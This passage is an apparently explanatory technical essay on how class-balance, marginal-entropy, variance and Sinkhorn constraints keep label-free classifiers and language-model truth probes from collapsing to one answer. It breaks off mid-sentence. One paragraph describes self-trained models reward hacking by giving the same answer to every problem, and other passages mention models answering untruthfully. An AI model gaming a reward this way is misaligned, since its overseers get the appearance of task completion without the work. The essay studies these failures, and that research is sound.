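# Class-balance and marginal-entropy constraints on classifiers and truth probes trained without labels

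## Why does a classifier trained without labels need a constraint on its class proportions?

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and returns a probability for each of several classes. Engineers usually train a classifier on examples that people have labelled. Label-free training uses only the inputs, and adjusts the classifier until its outputs have some property that correct answers would also have. This property is usually a kind of agreement. For example, two crops of one photograph show the same object, so a correct classifier puts both in the same class. A statement and its negation cannot both be true, so a correct classifier labels one true and the other false.

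Label-free methods are common in image recognition and have also spread to language models, for a different reason. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes them as a way to get truthful outputs on tasks beyond human ability, where people can no longer supply reliable labels.

A classifier trained only for agreement can satisfy its objective by ignoring the input and giving the same output every time, which is called collapse. A common remedy is to constrain the answers over a whole batch, for example by requiring that half of the statements be classified as true. But the real proportion is unknown without labels, so the constraint has to assume one. What do the various constraints assume, and what happens when the assumption is wrong?

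### Ten statements

Suppose a classifier reads ten statements, six true and four false, and a paraphrase of each. For each of the twenty texts, it returns a probability p that the text is true. Training minimises two terms. The consistency term is the squared difference between the probabilities for a statement and its paraphrase. The confidence term, which penalises uncertainty, is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest when p is 0.5.

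If the classifier returns p = 1 for all twenty texts, every statement gets the same answer as its paraphrase and every answer is fully confident. Both terms are then zero, which is the best possible score. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to assign 0 or 1 to the ten statements and give each paraphrase the same value. All of them score zero, including the correct one, so the objective ranks them equally.

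The constant solutions are also among the easiest to reach. A linear classifier multiplies the features of a text by weights, adds an offset and maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. If every weight is zero and the offset is large, it labels every text "true". To classify texts correctly, it needs weights that separate truth from everything else the features encode.

The confidence term excludes a classifier that returns 0.5 for every text. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) added such a term for that reason to its truth probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and scores statements as true or false. The term does not penalize a classifier that confidently gives every text the same answer.

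### Measuring the answers of a whole batch

The difference between answering "true" to everything and answering correctly is visible only across many answers. The classifier gives each input i a list of class probabilities, pᵢ, and the batch marginal p̄ is the average of these lists over a batch or dataset. If the classifier calls six of ten statements true and four false, all with full confidence, the batch marginal is 0.6 for "true" and 0.4 for "false".

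Entropy measures how evenly a list of probabilities spreads over the classes. For two classes with probabilities q and 1 − q it is

H(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q).

With logarithms to base 2, H rises from 0 at q = 0 to a maximum of 1 at q = 1/2 and falls back to 0 at q = 1 (*Three tutorial lectures on entropy and counting*, 2014). Applying H to each prediction and averaging the results gives the conditional entropy, which is low when each prediction is confident. Applying H to the batch marginal gives the marginal entropy, which is highest when the classifier predicts all classes equally often. The base rate π is the true share of the positive class, here 0.6.

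| Classifier | Share of "true" in the batch marginal | Conditional entropy | Marginal entropy | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "True" for all ten | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Correct answers | 0.6 | 0 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Correct except for one true statement called false | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| p = 0.5 for all ten | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | no verdicts |

Requiring high marginal entropy rules out a classifier that confidently gives every input the same answer, and requiring low conditional entropy rules out one that is undecided on every input. Many methods maximise mutual information, which is the marginal entropy minus the conditional entropy. The middle rows of the table show a small example of the difficulty. A classifier with one error has a slightly higher marginal entropy than the correct classifier, because the correct answers are not split evenly between the classes.

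### Collapse in practice

*CAMA* (Kang and Guo, 2026) shows why training on confidence alone can lead to the constant solution in practice. The paper studies test-time adaptation, in which a trained model keeps updating itself on unlabelled test data, usually by lowering the conditional entropy of its predictions. It uses vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with a text description of each class.

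The argument has two steps. Noise or blur moves the internal features of different images closer together. If the features come close enough, a single class, the one whose text description lies nearest to their common direction, ranks first for every image in the batch. Entropy minimisation then does the rest. For any prediction the largest probability is at least exp(−h), where h is the entropy of that prediction in natural logarithms. If the same class ranks first for every input, averaging over the batch gives

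p̄ₖ ≥ exp(−L),

where p̄ₖ is that class's share of the batch marginal and L is the conditional entropy. At L = 0.1 the share is at least 0.90, and at L = 0.01 at least 0.99. As L goes to zero, the share goes to one. Nor does training escape by changing the ranking, since the gradient raises the leading class's score the most. Kang and Guo tested seven vision-language models on corrupted images and observed collapse on nearly all of them. The bound itself needs the premise that one class leads everywhere. Where the initial predictions are varied, entropy minimisation may sharpen them without harm.

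*ZeroSiam* (2025) describes two shortcuts in the same setting. The model can increase the magnitude of its scores, which lowers the entropy without changing any answer, or it can align all its scores with one dominant class.

Language models trained on their own answers have a version of this problem. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a model produces several answers to each problem, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the majority answer and 0 otherwise. A model that gives the same answer to every problem always earns the reward. This would be the simplest form of reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports from earlier work that prolonged training on rewards derived from a model's own outputs can lead to reward hacking and a breakdown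 in performance.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, encountered the constant solution while searching for labels instead of training weights. Their algorithm looks for a set of true/false labels in which a language model can predict each label from all the others. After a long list of examples labelled "true", one more "true" is easy to predict, so a uniform labelling inflates the score. They therefore subtract a penalty for logical contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same maths problem "true". An advantage of this penalty is that it doesn't require specifying class proportions. Taken literally, though, it doesn't prevent the algorithm from labelling everything "false", because then no two rival answers are both labelled "true".

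### Two ratios of true to false

One possible solution is to build the dataset so that true and false statements occur equally often. Burns and colleagues do this with contrast pairs. A contrast pair completes the same question once with the positive answer and once with the negative answer, such as "Is a cat a mammal? Yes" and "Is a cat a mammal? No". Exactly one completion in each pair is true, so half of all completions are true whatever the questions are.

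This one half is the share of completions that are true. It is easy to confuse with the base rate π, which for yes/no questions is the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes". Suppose that two of ten questions have the correct answer "yes". The ten pairs contain twenty completions, of which ten are true, namely two of the "yes" completions and eight of the "no" completions. The base rate is 0.2, and pairing does not change it.

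With paired completions, a classifier can still collapse by giving every question the same answer. A classifier that calls every completion true breaks the consistency requirement, because the probabilities of the two completions should add up to 1 and here add up to 2. But a classifier that answers "yes" to every question meets the requirement with full confidence, since it gives each "yes" completion probability 1 and each "no" completion probability 0. Its batch marginal over the twenty completions is half true and half false, even though its answer is the same for all ten questions.

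A balance constraint on completions therefore excludes no consistent classifier of contrast pairs, since all of them already satisfy it. A balance constraint on questions excludes the constant answer by assuming a value for π. Burns and colleagues balanced the labels of their datasets before they trained their probe (contrast-consistent search, which also centres the activations), so the value one half was correct by construction, but balancing questions in this way requires knowing the answers first.

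### Asking for spread instead of balance

A milder constraint requires the outputs to vary but doesn't set how often each should occur. It comes from joint-embedding learning, where a network turns two views of an image into two vectors, called embeddings, and training pulls them together. There are no classes at this stage, but *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning* (Assran, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) points out that a network can still satisfy the objective by producing the same vector for every image.

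Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, prevent this with a variance penalty, a loss term that punishes outputs whose spread over the batch is too small. For each coordinate of the embedding the penalty is

max(0, γ − S),

where S is the standard deviation of that coordinate over the batch and γ is a target, which they set to 1. The formula is a hinge: below the target the penalty grows in proportion to the shortfall, and above the target it is zero. Using the standard deviation in place of the variance turns out to be crucial. The derivative of the variance with respect to one output is proportional to that output's distance from the batch mean, so it fades as the outputs converge, and a nearly collapsed batch would receive almost no push apart. The derivative of the standard deviation divides by the spread and cancels the fading.

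The variance penalty works against complete collapse. Bardes and colleagues trained four variants of their network for 100 passes over ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, then tested a simple classifier, trained with labels, on the resulting features. With neither the variance penalty nor a second term that decorrelates the coordinates, all four variants collapsed. Accuracy was 56.2 to 57.5 per cent with the variance penalty alone and 67.3 to 68.7 per cent with both terms. The variance penalty alone still allows many coordinates to carry the same information. Wu, Balestriero and Levine (2026) say in *VISReg* that even with both terms, the embeddings may lack the full distributional shape that stable training requires, because variances and covariances are only second-order statistics.

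A single yes/no verdict is simpler, because its distribution depends only on q, the share of positive verdicts. If "yes" is coded as 1 and "no" as 0, the variance of the verdicts over the batch is q(1 − q) and their marginal entropy is H(q). Both are zero when all verdicts are the same and peak at q = 0.5, so maximising either one pushes the classifier towards an even split. A hinge that only penalises a standard deviation below a target γ is less strict. The standard deviation √(q(1 − q)) reaches γ for every q between (1 − √(1 − 4γ²))/2 and (1 + √(1 − 4γ²))/2.

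| Constraint on hard verdicts | Positive shares it accepts |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation at least 0.1 | 0.01 to 0.99 |
| Standard deviation at least 0.3 | 0.10 to 0.90 |
| Standard deviation at least 0.4 | 0.20 to 0.80 |
| Standard deviation at least 0.5 | 0.50 only |
| Equipartition | 0.50 only |

Equipartition requires every class to receive the same number of examples, and Sinkhorn balancing enforces this by rescaling a table of assignments. A reward for marginal entropy also has no flat region. It pushes the class share towards one half from any other value, and how far the share moves depends on the reward's weight relative to the other loss terms. The hinge is flat within its range. With a target of 0.3, it scores shares of 0.2 and 0.5 the same, so the choice between them depends on the rest of the objective.

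The range also holds when the predictions are probabilities between 0 and 1 rather than hard labels. Probabilities with mean m have a variance of at most m(1 − m), so a standard deviation of 0.3 still implies a mean between 0.1 and 0.9. The variance penalty also excludes the classifier that returns 0.5 for every input, which maximizes marginal entropy.

However, this tolerance comes from the hinge and is easily lost. Assran and colleagues analyse a simplified VICReg loss that penalises variances both above and below 1. They prove that when agreement between views is weighted much more heavily than the rest of the loss, the loss becomes a variant of K-means, a clustering method that works best when clusters are about equal in size. They conclude that VICReg has a hidden bias towards equal-sized clusters, as do methods that reward marginal entropy or impose equipartition. The proof covers only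 the simplified loss, so it does not show that a hinge with a low target has the same bias.

Maximising variance without labels also favours features that divide the data evenly. EleutherAI's VINC-S, a method for training truth probes, looks for a direction in activation space along which scores vary much between statements but little between paraphrases of the same statement. Suppose a fraction π of questions have the answer "yes", and the "yes" and "no" questions sit at two points a distance d apart along some direction. The variance is then d²π(1 − π). A feature that divides the questions evenly gets 0.25d², while one that applies to 5 per cent of them gets 0.0475d², so the rarer feature needs a gap about 2.3 times as wide to reach the same variance. EleutherAI had suspected that the variance term was unprincipled, but found that it mattered, though all the effects were small. On harder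 questions, in contexts where the language model answers untruthfully, the best settings reached an AUROC (the probability that a random true example scores above a random false one) of 0.648, against 0.63 for a simple probe fitted with labels.

A hinge therefore replaces an exact assumption about π with a looser one, and someone still has to choose the target. A target of 0.3 leaves correct verdicts unpenalised only if the rarer class makes up at least a tenth of the data. Canavan and colleagues give the example of a search for malicious code, where most programs are likely to be benign. If one program in a hundred is malicious, the correct verdicts have a standard deviation of just under 0.1, and a hinge at 0.3 penalises them. Under equipartition, even the best possible classifier labels 49 harmless programs malicious for every program that is actually malicious.

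## How does maximizing marginal entropy prevent a single-class solution?

Mutual information, the marginal entropy minus the conditional entropy, measures how much one can learn about the input from the predicted class. If a classifier answers "true" to every input, one learns nothing from its answer, and the mutual information is zero, the lowest possible value. Maximising mutual information therefore rules out this constant answer, which would be one of the best solutions if the classifier were trained only to minimise conditional entropy.

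### From mutual information to two entropies

Pick one of N inputs at random and draw a class from the classifier's probabilities for it. Let pᵢₖ be the probability of class k on input i, and p̄ₖ the share of class k in the batch marginal. The mutual information is

I = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ pᵢₖ log(pᵢₖ / p̄ₖ).

The logarithm of the ratio equals log pᵢₖ − log p̄ₖ, so the sum splits into two parts. The first part is the conditional entropy with a minus sign. In the second part p̄ₖ is the same for every input, so averaging over i turns pᵢₖ into p̄ₖ and leaves −Σₖ p̄ₖ log p̄ₖ, the marginal entropy. Hence

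I = H(p̄) − (1/N) Σᵢ H(pᵢ).

The first formula also shows why collapse scores zero. For a single input, the inner sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of its prediction from the batch marginal. KL divergence is zero if two lists of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. If every input gets the same prediction, whatever it is, each prediction equals the average and I is zero, but if the predictions differ at all, I is positive.

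| Probability of "true" for ten statements | Marginal entropy | Conditional entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 for all ten | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.7 for all ten | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 0.8 for five, 0.2 for five | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 1 for five, 0 for five | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The effect on training is easiest to see with two classes. Suppose the classifier computes a score aᵢ for each input and converts it to a probability pᵢ with the logistic function. Using natural logarithms, the derivative of I with respect to aᵢ is

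(1/N) pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) [logit(pᵢ) − logit(p̄)], where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)).

Maximising mutual information raises a statement's probability pᵢ if it is above the batch average and lowers it if it is below. If the average is 0.97, a statement with a probability of 0.9 is pushed down, whereas minimising conditional entropy alone would push it up because 0.9 is above 0.5. The statements with the lowest probability of being true move towards "false" first.

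If all predictions are identical, pᵢ equals p̄ everywhere and the derivative of the mutual information is zero. If they are all very close to 1, the factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) makes the derivative tiny. Maximizing mutual information therefore moves a classifier away from collapse while its predictions still differ, but does little once it has collapsed completely.

### Choosing among even splits

The objective goes back to 1991, when Bridle, Heading and MacKay derived it in *Unsupervised Classifiers, Mutual Information and 'Phantom Targets'* for any network that outputs class probabilities. They called low conditional entropy "firmness" and high marginal entropy "fairness". They also warned that a sufficiently flexible classifier can maximise the objective with any confident split into equal parts, even if the parts don't match natural classes.

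The ten statements from the previous section, six true and four false, can be split into five labeled true and five labeled false in 252 ways. Every such split has a mutual information of 1, compared with 0.97 for the correct answers, so the objective can't distinguish among them. Only six of these splits contain a single error, and the average number of errors is five, the same as expected from tossing a coin. Something other than the objective must select a useful split.

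Bridle and colleagues drew 30 points from a single round cloud and trained a classifier with ten classes on them. The data contained no separate groups, yet the classifier divided the plane into regions with roughly equal numbers of points. The regions had simple shapes because the classifier could not form complicated ones.

In 2010, Gomes, Krause and Perona, in *Discriminative Clustering by Regularized Information Maximization*, made simplicity part of the objective. They maximise

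I − λ Σₖ ‖wₖ‖²,

where wₖ holds the weights that a linear classifier uses for class k, and λ sets the price of large weights. Without this penalty, a classifier can gain by dividing the data ever more finely. Three equal classes with confident predictions have a mutual information of log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, while fifty equal classes have 5.64 bits. In the extreme case each data point gets a class of its own.

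Gomes and colleagues compared the objectives on a small dataset with three clusters. With conditional entropy alone, training removed boundaries between classes. With mutual information alone, it broke the clusters into fragments. With a penalty on the weights added to mutual information, training started from fifty possible classes and ended with three that contained any data. An empty class adds nothing to the penalty because its weights shrink to zero, so the penalty's strength, λ, determines how many classes keep data.

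They then clustered 1,400 photographs, 350 each of faces, motorbikes, aeroplanes and T-shirts. The method matched the true categories best when it found four clusters, and it beat spectral clustering and maximum-margin clustering at every number of clusters tested. The categories were of equal size, so the method's preference for balanced clusters suited the data. On chemical compounds labelled by their activity in an anti-cancer screen, the method again agreed best with the labels, but no method scored above about 0.06 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement.

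A penalty on weights favours smooth boundaries but does little to specify which differences between images are important. Hu, Miyato and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Discrete Representations via Information Maximizing Self-Augmented Training*, replaced it with a consistency term, which penalises a deep network for changing its prediction when the input changes slightly. Their method, IMSAT, either distorts an image at random or searches for the small change that most affects the prediction. The consistency term alone would permit a constant prediction, but the mutual information term excludes it.

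On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, IMSAT reached 98.4 per cent accuracy, while a network of the same size with a penalty on its weights reached 58.5 per cent. Both methods favoured classes of equal size, so the difference came from how they chose among the possible splits. Hu and colleagues measured accuracy after matching clusters to the true classes in the best possible way. On a set of 100 types of handwritten characters, accuracy rose from 24.0 to 70.0 per cent when they also required predictions to stay the same when the images were rotated, shifted or scaled. But the consistency term has to suit the data. On newsgroup posts, the earlier linear method with a weight penalty scored 50.9 per cent and IMSAT only 31.1.

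Ji, Henriques and Vedaldi (2018), in *Invariant Information Clustering for Unsupervised Image Classification and Segmentation*, put consistency and balance into a single quantity. They measure the mutual information between the class of an image, z, and the class of a randomly altered copy, z′. For each pair, the network returns two lists of probabilities. Multiplying every entry of one list by every entry of the other gives a square table, and averaging the tables over the batch gives P, where Pₖₗ is the probability that the image falls in class k and its copy in class l. The objective is

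I(z, z′) = Σₖ Σₗ Pₖₗ log[Pₖₗ / (Pₖ Pₗ)] = H(z) − H(z | z′),

where Pₖ and Pₗ are the row and column totals. The second entropy is lowest when the class of the copy determines the class of the image.

If a classifier answers "true" to all ten statements and their paraphrases, all the probability is in one cell and I(z, z′) is zero. It is also zero if the classifier splits its answers evenly but its answers to a statement and its paraphrase are unrelated, because every cell then holds 0.25. If the classifier answers "true" to five statements and "false" to the other five, and always gives the paraphrase the same answer, I(z, z′) is 1. It is also 1 if the classifier splits its answers evenly and always gives the paraphrase the opposite answer, because I(z, z′) measures how well one answer predicts the other, not whether they agree.

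Ji and colleagues trained networks from random starting weights on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, and STL10, a similar collection with larger images. Both datasets have ten classes of roughly equal size. The networks reached 61.7 per cent accuracy on CIFAR10 and 59.6 per cent on STL10, compared with 52.2 and 53.0 per cent for the best earlier methods in their comparison. A second output layer with more clusters than true classes contributed much of the gain on STL10. Without it, accuracy there fell to 43.8 per cent.

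### The uniform prior inside the objective

Maximising marginal entropy is the same as bringing the batch marginal close to the uniform distribution U, which gives each of K classes the share 1/K. The KL divergence between the two is

KL(p̄ ‖ U) = Σₖ p̄ₖ log(p̄ₖ / (1/K)) = log K − H(p̄).

Since log K is fixed, raising H(p̄) lowers the divergence by the same amount. A base rate of one half is therefore an assumption of every two-class objective that maximises marginal entropy, whether or not it is stated.

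To change the assumption, Gomes and colleagues replace U with any reference distribution q that describes the expected class sizes, and minimise KL(p̄ ‖ q) instead. The table gives this divergence in bits for three choices of q.

| Share of "true" answers | Prior 0.5 "true" | Prior 0.6 "true" | Prior 0.99 "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 0.03 | 0 | 1.70 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.03 | 2.33 |

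With a prior of 0.6, the correct answers to the ten statements have zero divergence and score higher than any even split. An unequal prior can also help identify which class is "true". Swapping "true" and "false" in every answer doesn't change the score under a uniform prior, but under a prior of 0.6 it moves the share of "true" from 0.6 to 0.4 and lowers the score by 0.12 bits.

But a correct prior protects poorly against collapse when one class is rare. If 99 per cent of statements are true and the prior is 0.99, the penalty for answering "true" to everything is only 0.0145 bits, about a seventieth of the penalty under a uniform prior. It is this small because the collapsed classifier's class proportions are almost right, even though it misclassifies every false statement. Reversing the arguments of the divergence would penalize this collapse heavily, because KL(q ‖ p̄) goes to infinity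 when a class with a positive prior receives no predictions.

Adding the divergence to the loss does not guarantee that the predicted class sizes will match the prior. In preliminary experiments, Hu and colleagues found that the sizes could remain far from it because the other loss terms outweighed the divergence. They therefore constrained the divergence to satisfy KL(p̄ ‖ q) ≤ δ, where δ is a small tolerance. They penalized any excess over δ, trained the classifier, and increased the penalty until the classifier satisfied the constraint.

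They set q to the uniform distribution and δ to 1 per cent of its entropy in all their benchmark experiments. For two classes, this tolerance would allow each class a share between about 0.44 and 0.56. One of their datasets, a sample of Reuters news stories, has four classes, the largest with 43 per cent of the stories. Even if the other three were equal in size, the true proportions would be 0.11 bits from uniform, more than five times the 0.02-bit tolerance.

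A classifier that labelled every story correctly and confidently would therefore have violated the constraint. The tolerance limits the largest predicted class to about 32 per cent of the stories, which forces roughly a tenth of all stories into the wrong class. IMSAT reached 71.0 per cent accuracy on this dataset, well below the maximum of about 89 per cent that the constraint allows, so the constraint can explain only part of its errors. K-means, which has no explicit balance term, reached 54.1 per cent, so IMSAT did better on this moderately unbalanced dataset even with a wrong prior.

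### Weight and batch size

When marginal entropy is one term in a loss, its weight γ determines how strongly it can outweigh the other terms. Suppose six of ten statements are true. Labeling one of the six "false" changes the split from 6–4 to 5–5 and raises marginal entropy by 0.029 bits, which lowers the total loss if the other terms rise by less than 0.029γ. With nine true statements and one false, relabeling one of the nine raises marginal entropy by 0.253 bits, nearly nine times as much. Because the term has a weak effect near an even split and a strong effect far from it, a weight that does little harm on nearly balanced data may produce many errors when one class is rare.

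A classifier can still collapse to one class if marginal entropy has too little weight relative to the penalty on the classifier's parameters. In the objective of Gomes and colleagues, a constant classifier scores zero because it has zero mutual information and no parameter penalty. If the penalty's strength, λ, is so large that every useful boundary adds more penalty than information, the constant classifier is again the best solution.

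Ji and colleagues increased the weight of marginal entropy only where they had reason to expect classes of equal size. They multiplied it by 1.5 when dividing images into regions on two datasets with three classes each, and gained 1.2 to 3.2 percentage points. They justified this by saying that the datasets were balanced and the batches were large, with about three million predictions per batch in one case.

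Batch size matters because the marginal is an average over the data. Bridle and colleagues computed it exactly, using one pass through the training set to find the average outputs and a second to adjust the network. This is slow on large datasets, so later methods estimate the marginal from each batch. The estimated entropy is too low on average. If a classifier is always confident and calls exactly half of a large dataset true, the marginal entropy is 1 bit, but the average over random batches of ten is 0.92 bits, because most batches are not split exactly five to five. For batches of two, the average is 0.5 bits. In a batch of one, the marginal is the prediction itself, so the two entropies cancel and mutual information is always zero.

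Hu and colleagues show that the error always has this direction. KL divergence is a convex function, so by Jensen's inequality its average over batches is at least as large as its value on the whole dataset:

E[KL(p̄_batch ‖ q)] ≥ KL(p̄ ‖ q).

They regard this as a justification for using batches, since the left side is an upper bound on the right, and lowering it lowers that bound. But the substitution changes the objective. For two classes with an average prediction near one half, the left side exceeds the right by about 2V/n nats, where V is the variance of the predictions across inputs and n is the batch size. Predictions that differ more between inputs raise V, so a small batch slightly favours less confident predictions. At n = 10 the excess is at most 0.05, compared with a gain of up to 0.69 from confident predictions. At n = 250, which Hu and colleagues used, it is at most 0.002.

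A batch of 250 confident predictions can cover at most 250 of 1,000 classes, so its marginal entropy cannot exceed log 250, even if the classifier uses all classes equally over the whole dataset. Methods with many classes therefore need large batches or an average that includes predictions from earlier batches.

Another option is to balance the labels directly before training on them, which removes the weight on marginal entropy. *Rethinking Semi-Supervised Node Classification with Self-Supervised Graph Clustering* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with Sinkhorn balancing for the unlabelled nodes of a partly labelled network.

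### Finding labels with foundation models

Foundation models, trained on large and varied datasets, produce features in which many human categories are easy to separate. In *Let Go of Your Labels with Unsupervised Transfer*, Gadetsky, Jiang and Brbić (2024) use these features to label a new dataset. Their method, TURTLE, searches for labels that a linear classifier can reproduce with the widest possible margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest data points.

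TURTLE's search alternates between training two linear models on fixed features. The first, the task encoder, assigns class probabilities to each image. The second, a classifier, trains for ten steps to reproduce those probabilities, and TURTLE then updates the task encoder to reduce the classifier's loss. If TURTLE uses features from two foundation models, each set of features has its own task encoder and classifier, and TURTLE averages the two encoders' outputs to get the proposed labels.

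Here too, the best solution without a constraint is to put every image in one class. No boundary then has to pass between any of the images, so the margin is as large as it can be in every set of features. Gadetsky and colleagues exclude this solution by minimising

L − γ Σₘ H(τ̄ₘ),

where L is the classifiers' loss, τ̄ₘ is the batch marginal of the encoder for foundation model m, and γ is 10 by default. They report that the results are robust to the choice of γ.

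The sum has a separate entropy term for each encoder. If one encoder assigned every image to class A and the other assigned every image to class B, their average output would be split evenly between the classes, although neither encoder's output depended on the image. With separate terms, each encoder's marginal entropy would be zero, so there would be no reward.

The classifiers' loss L is cross-entropy against the proposed probabilities, which equals the entropy of the proposal plus its KL divergence from the classifier's output. L therefore contains a conditional entropy term, though the formula doesn't list one separately, and lowering L also favours confident labels. In this respect TURTLE resembles the earlier mutual information methods, but it puts more weight on balance and uses the margin to choose among even splits. *Discriminative Entropy Clustering* (2023) also links clustering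 by entropy to explicit margin maximisation, and it disputes earlier claims that such clustering is similar to K-means.

Gadetsky and colleagues tested TURTLE on 26 image datasets, using batches of 10,000 images, or the whole dataset if it was smaller. With features from two models, CLIP and DINOv2, it reached 72.9 per cent accuracy on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, 5.5 points above the best previous result without labels. It also beat CLIP's own classifier, which relies on written descriptions of the classes, on 15 of the 26 datasets. On five datasets, TURTLE with CLIP features alone came within three points of a linear classifier trained on all the labels. Across datasets, its accuracy correlated strongly (0.87) with the linear classifier's, as one would expect if finding the right split depends mostly on having good features.

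The paper lists the number of classes as the only supervision that TURTLE needs, but the entropy term adds an assumption about their sizes. For a dataset with ten equal classes, knowing the number of classes also gives their proportions. A yes/no question always has two classes, regardless of how many answers are "yes".

*Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners* (2025) applies label-free inference to language models, which learn a task from unlabelled examples in their prompt. Adding a marginal-entropy term to Wen and colleagues' label search would rule out the all-"false" labelling that their contradiction penalty permits, but it would also introduce an assumption about class proportions.

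## How does Sinkhorn balancing force classes to equal size?

Sinkhorn balancing sets the class sizes before the classifier trains, instead of rewarding balance in the loss. An algorithm labels every input in a batch or dataset so that all classes have the same total. The classifier then trains on these labels as if people had supplied them.

### Labelling as an assignment problem

Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019), in *Self-Labelling via Simultaneous Clustering and Representation Learning*, begin with the usual loss of supervised training, the cross-entropy

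E = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the classifier gives to the label yᵢ of input xᵢ. Without labels, one could try to choose both the labels and the classifier so that E is small. But E falls to zero if every input has the same label and the classifier always predicts it. Asano and colleagues exclude this solution by equipartition: each of the K classes must receive N/K of the N inputs. If N/K is not a whole number, class sizes may differ by one.

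For a given classifier, the best labels are those with the highest total log-probability among all even splits. Trying every split is hopeless, since a hundred statements have about 10²⁹ of them. But the problem is a case of optimal transport, the mathematics of moving goods at the lowest total cost. Each input is a supplier with one unit to send, and each class is a warehouse with room for N/K units. Sending input i to class k costs −log pᵢₖ, which is low if the classifier finds the class likely. If Qᵢₖ is the amount sent, the task is to minimise

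Σᵢ Σₖ Qᵢₖ (−log pᵢₖ)

subject to Σₖ Qᵢₖ = 1 for every input and Σᵢ Qᵢₖ = N/K for every class.

The amounts may be fractions, which makes the task a linear program that can be solved in polynomial time. Allowing fractions doesn't lower the minimum cost, because at least one optimal solution sends only whole units.

Standard solvers are still too slow for millions of images and thousands of classes. Asano and colleagues therefore use a fast approximation that Marco Cuturi published in 2013. It subtracts an entropy term from the cost, which becomes

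Σᵢ Σₖ Qᵢₖ (−log pᵢₖ) − (1/λ) Σᵢ H(qᵢ),

where qᵢ is the list of amounts that input i sends to the classes. This is not the marginal entropy of the previous section, which can no longer change once the class totals are fixed. The new term rewards uncertainty about individual inputs, so it makes the labels softer. With a large λ the term is weak and the labels are close to 0 or 1. With a small λ each input spreads over several classes.

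### The Sinkhorn-Knopp iteration

The entropy term gives the solution a simple form. Setting the derivative of the cost to zero, with one multiplier for each constraint, shows that log Qᵢₖ is λ log pᵢₖ plus a number that depends only on the input and a number that depends only on the class. Hence

Qᵢₖ = βᵢ αₖ pᵢₖ^λ.

Only the factors αₖ and βᵢ remain to be found, and the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm finds them by alternate rescaling. Write the probabilities in a table with a row for each input and a column for each class. Then:

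1. Raise every entry to the power λ.
2. Multiply each column by the factor that brings its total to N/K.
3. Divide each row by its sum, so that it adds up to 1 again.
4. Return to step 2, because the row step has disturbed the column totals, and stop when they are close enough to N/K.

Suppose a classifier gives four statements log-odds of 3, 2, 1.5 and −1. The log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), so a positive value means "probably true". The probabilities of "true" are therefore 0.953, 0.881, 0.818 and 0.269. They add up to 2.92 and the probabilities of "false" add up to 1.08, but equipartition requires each sum to be 2.

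With λ = 1, the first column step multiplies every entry for "true" by 0.685 and every entry for "false" by 1.852. The third statement's entries change from 0.818 and 0.182 to 0.560 and 0.338. Dividing each by their sum, 0.898, gives 0.624 and 0.376. The table shows how the probability of "true" changes over further rounds.

| Log-odds of the statement | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Limit |
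|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.881 | 0.838 | 0.822 | 0.816 | 0.814 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.732 | 0.656 | 0.629 | 0.621 | 0.617 |
| 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.624 | 0.536 | 0.507 | 0.498 | 0.494 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.120 | 0.087 | 0.078 | 0.075 | 0.074 |
| Total for "true" | 2.92 | 2.36 | 2.12 | 2.04 | 2.01 | 2.00 |

Each round removes about two thirds of the remaining excess. In the fourth round, the third statement's probability of being true drops below one half, although the classifier had put it at 0.82. It drops only because two other statements had higher scores and the "true" class is limited to two statements.

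Asano and colleagues alternate this labelling with training. The network learns to predict the current labels, then the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm computes new ones from the network's predictions. Each round of rescaling takes time proportional to the number of inputs times the number of classes, and on ImageNet the labels converge within two minutes on a graphics processor. The network also trains on distorted and cropped copies of the images, so that it learns labels that don't depend on such changes.

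Both steps lower the same quantity, which guarantees convergence to a local optimum. An earlier method, DeepCluster, lacks this guarantee because its two steps minimise different losses. It labels images by K-means clustering, then trains a network to predict those labels. A network that maps every image to the same point would minimise both losses. Asano and colleagues explain that DeepCluster avoids this outcome through implementation details, such as drawing images from small clusters more often.

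They also show that, if the labels and predictions agree, the cross-entropy equals a constant minus the mutual information between the label and the input's identity. Maximising this mutual information favours classes of equal size, which equipartition imposes in advance.

### With two classes, the cut-off is the median

For yes/no questions the whole procedure reduces to moving a threshold. Let sᵢ be the log-odds of statement i. In the balanced table, the ratio of the entry for "true" to the entry for "false" is

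(α_true / α_false) × (pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))^λ,

because the row factor βᵢ cancels. Taking logarithms gives the new log-odds:

λsᵢ + log(α_true / α_false).

The second term is the same for every statement, so balancing multiplies all the log-odds by λ and then adds the same constant to each. In the example, λ is 1 and the constant converges to −1.52, which lowers the third statement's log-odds from 1.5 to just below zero.

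Without the entropy term, the labels are hard and the result is simpler still. The total log-probability of a set of labels is

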